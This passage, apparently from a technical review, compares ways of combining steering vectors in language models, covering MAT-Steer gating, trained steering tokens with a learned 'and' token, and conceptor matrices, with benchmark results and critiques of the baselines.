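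Gates can reduce interference even between vectors that overlap, because the second-order interaction is proportional to the product of the vectors' strengths. If the honesty gate is at 0.9 on a token and the kindness gate is at 0.1, the interaction there is 9% of what it would be with both gates fully open. Gating helps less when the same words have to express both traits.

On Llama-3.1-8B, MAT-Steer raised accuracy on multiple-choice tests of truthfulness, toxicity and bias:

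| Method | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.9% | 48.1% | 51.8% |
| Earlier steering method (ITI) | 52.7% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers (DPO) | 56.1% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| MAT-Steer | 61.9% | 57.6% | 60.3% |

Each question tests only one attribute, so these scores show that one set of vectors can help on three tests, but not that one reply can express three traits. Nguyen and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade free-text replies on five qualities, including helpfulness and coherence. MAT-Steer had the higher average grade in 72% of comparisons with ITI, though an average of five grades can be high even when one quality has got worse.

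Nguyen and colleagues also measured what each penalty contributes on the truthfulness test. Matching the distributions alone gave 53.8%. The sparsity penalty raised this by 2.9 points, the penalty for changing good responses by 1.7, and the penalty on cosines by only 0.6. Restoring the length added 2.1 points in the full method. The search for the best settings gave the cosine penalty a weight of 0.1, the smallest nonzero value available, compared with 0.9 for the others. At least on this test, steering fewer tokens helped more than making the vectors perpendicular.

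Another comparison is meant to show that steering only the tokens the gates pick works better than steering all of them, but it seems to mix scores from two models. Its baseline scores are identical to the paper's scores elsewhere for Qwen2.5-7B, while its MAT-Steer scores are those for Llama. The sparsity result is better evidence for the gates.

MAT-Steer needs labelled examples of every attribute, and adding an attribute means retraining the whole set. It also did poorly in tests by Ghasemi and colleagues. On pairs from their set of resisted traits, it scored 1.51, compared with 1.42 for no steering and 2.04 for a plain sum. When the aim was shorter replies along with helpfulness and coherence, MAT-Steer raised the verbosity grade from 2.71 to 2.89 out of 4. Researchers rarely tune a rival method as carefully as their own, but these results suggest that learned gates may not transfer easily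 to new traits.

### Trained tokens and a trained "and"

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) train one new input vector for each behaviour instead of editing the activations directly. They place this vector after the user's prompt, and the model processes it through all its layers as if it were another word.

Training uses the model as its own teacher. One copy reads the prompt x with a written instruction, such as "Answer in French", and the other reads x with the new token. The token's numbers change until both copies give similar probabilities for the answer y, which means minimising

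KL( P(y | x, instruction) ‖ P(y | x, token) )

A second stage freezes these tokens and uses pairs of instructions to train an "and" token that goes between two behaviours. An extra penalty keeps this token perpendicular to the behaviour tokens so that it doesn't represent a behaviour of its own.

A program can easily check the 15 behaviours, which include the language of a reply, its length in words and its use of capitals. Radevski and colleagues trained the "and" token with 11 of them and held out four: German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences. A reply counts as correct only if it satisfies every request. The table shows the percentage of correct replies from Qwen3-8B.

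| Method | Pairs, none held out | Pairs with a held-out behaviour | Triples, none held out | Triples with a held-out behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed steering vectors | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Tokens side by side | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Tokens with the ordinary word "and" | 82.9 | 66.4 | 68.8 | 47.1 |
| Tokens with the trained "and" | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
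| Trained "and" plus instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |

The "and" token was trained only on pairs, but it also works on triples and on other combinations absent from its training. We can use the results for single tokens to estimate how much combining them lowers the success rate. Single tokens succeed 94.7% of the time for the 11 behaviours and 83.2% for the held-out ones. If successes were independent, two of the 11 would both succeed 89.7% of the time, and three would all succeed 84.9% of the time. The measured rates of 90.9% and 83.1% are close to these predictions. Without the "and" token, pairs fall 8 points short of the prediction and triples fall 25 points short.

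The advantage over written instructions is less general. With held-out pairs, the tokens scored 67.0% in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and instructions scored 67.8%. In a small Gemma model, the figures were 37.4% and 39.9%. Using both together usually worked best. With four behaviours in Qwen3-14B, the tokens fell to 53.5%, compared with 64.4% for instructions, and the best and worst orders of the same tokens differed by 60 points on average. The order of the terms doesn't affect a sum of vectors at one layer.

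Addition itself probably didn't cause the near-total failure of the summed vectors. Radevski and colleagues added every vector at layer 10 with a strength of 3, chosen from tests of single behaviours, and they report no scores for the vectors alone. A grader gave the few correct replies an average quality of 1.1 out of 5, which suggests broken text, so the strength may have been far too high for a sum. Steering vectors may also be unsuited to requests such as "use 50 to 70 words". Earlier work had found that they work much less well than instructions for such requests.

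Training the tokens takes 50,000 examples per behaviour and access to the model's gradients, which is much more than a difference-in-means vector needs. The tokens also haven't been tested on harder combinations, such as honesty with kindness.

### Matrices, classifiers and the loss of a simple direction

An earlier alternative replaces the steering vector with a matrix. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, compute

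C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

h′ = βCh

where R records how the activations on a task's examples vary together, I is the identity matrix, and a and β are settings to tune. The matrix C, called a conceptor, keeps the directions in which those activations are large and shrinks the others. To combine two tasks, they use a version of the logical "and":

C₁ AND C₂ = (C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

The combined matrix keeps only the directions that both tasks use, whereas a sum keeps whatever either vector contains. If both matrices multiply a direction by 0.9, the combined matrix multiplies it by 0.82. If one multiplies it by 0.9 and the other by 0.1, the combined matrix multiplies it by 0.10.

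On three double tasks in GPT-J, such as translating a word into French and giving its opposite, the combined matrix did better than the average of two vectors. Postmus and Abreu tuned the strength for each method, so halving the vectors didn't put the average at a disadvantage. But they made these vectors by averaging activations on a task without subtracting anything, and a better baseline was available. On the single task of naming capitals, subtracting a general average raised the vector's accuracy from 32% to 64%, compared with 82% for the matrix. The matrix's main drawback is its size, since a model with 4,096 coordinates needs a matrix of almost 17 million numbers for each layer.

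Conceptors, rotations and gated sums change each activation in a way that depends on the activation itself, whereas a plain steering vector adds the same thing everywhere, like the constant offset used for word analogies in 2013. Hernandez and colleagues found that this kind of dependence also helped with facts, where a map that depended on the subject beat a constant offset.

LRCos, which combines a classifier with closeness to the starting word, involves a similar tradeoff for word analogies. It beat the average offset, but it doesn't represent the step from "happy" to "happiness" as a single vector. The steering methods lose a comparable amount of interpretability. With MAT-Steer, a developer can't say what the honesty vector adds without knowing which gates are open. With fitted strengths, the fairness vector may have a negative weight even when the combined vector pushes the model towards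 fairness.

Steering tokens are a partial exception, since the token for French is closest to the ordinary word "French", with a cosine of about 0.5. But the "and" token, which makes the combinations work, is the hardest to interpret, because its nearest words have cosines of about 0.1.

The comparison with LRCos was fair because the average offset used the same examples. Steering research mostly lacks an equivalent baseline, which would be a plain sum with a separate strength for each vector, tuned on the combination itself. Subbiah and colleagues tuned each vector alone. Ghasemi and colleagues calibrated their plain sum for each combination, but chose the largest strength that kept the text coherent, not the one with the best trait scores. Radevski and colleagues used one strength for everything. *Steer2Adapt* comes closest to the missing baseline, and its results suggest that a well-tuned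 sum can do considerably better than a single vector. Until someone tunes a sum of trait vectors in the same way, part of the reported advantage of rotations, gates and tokens could come from better tuning.
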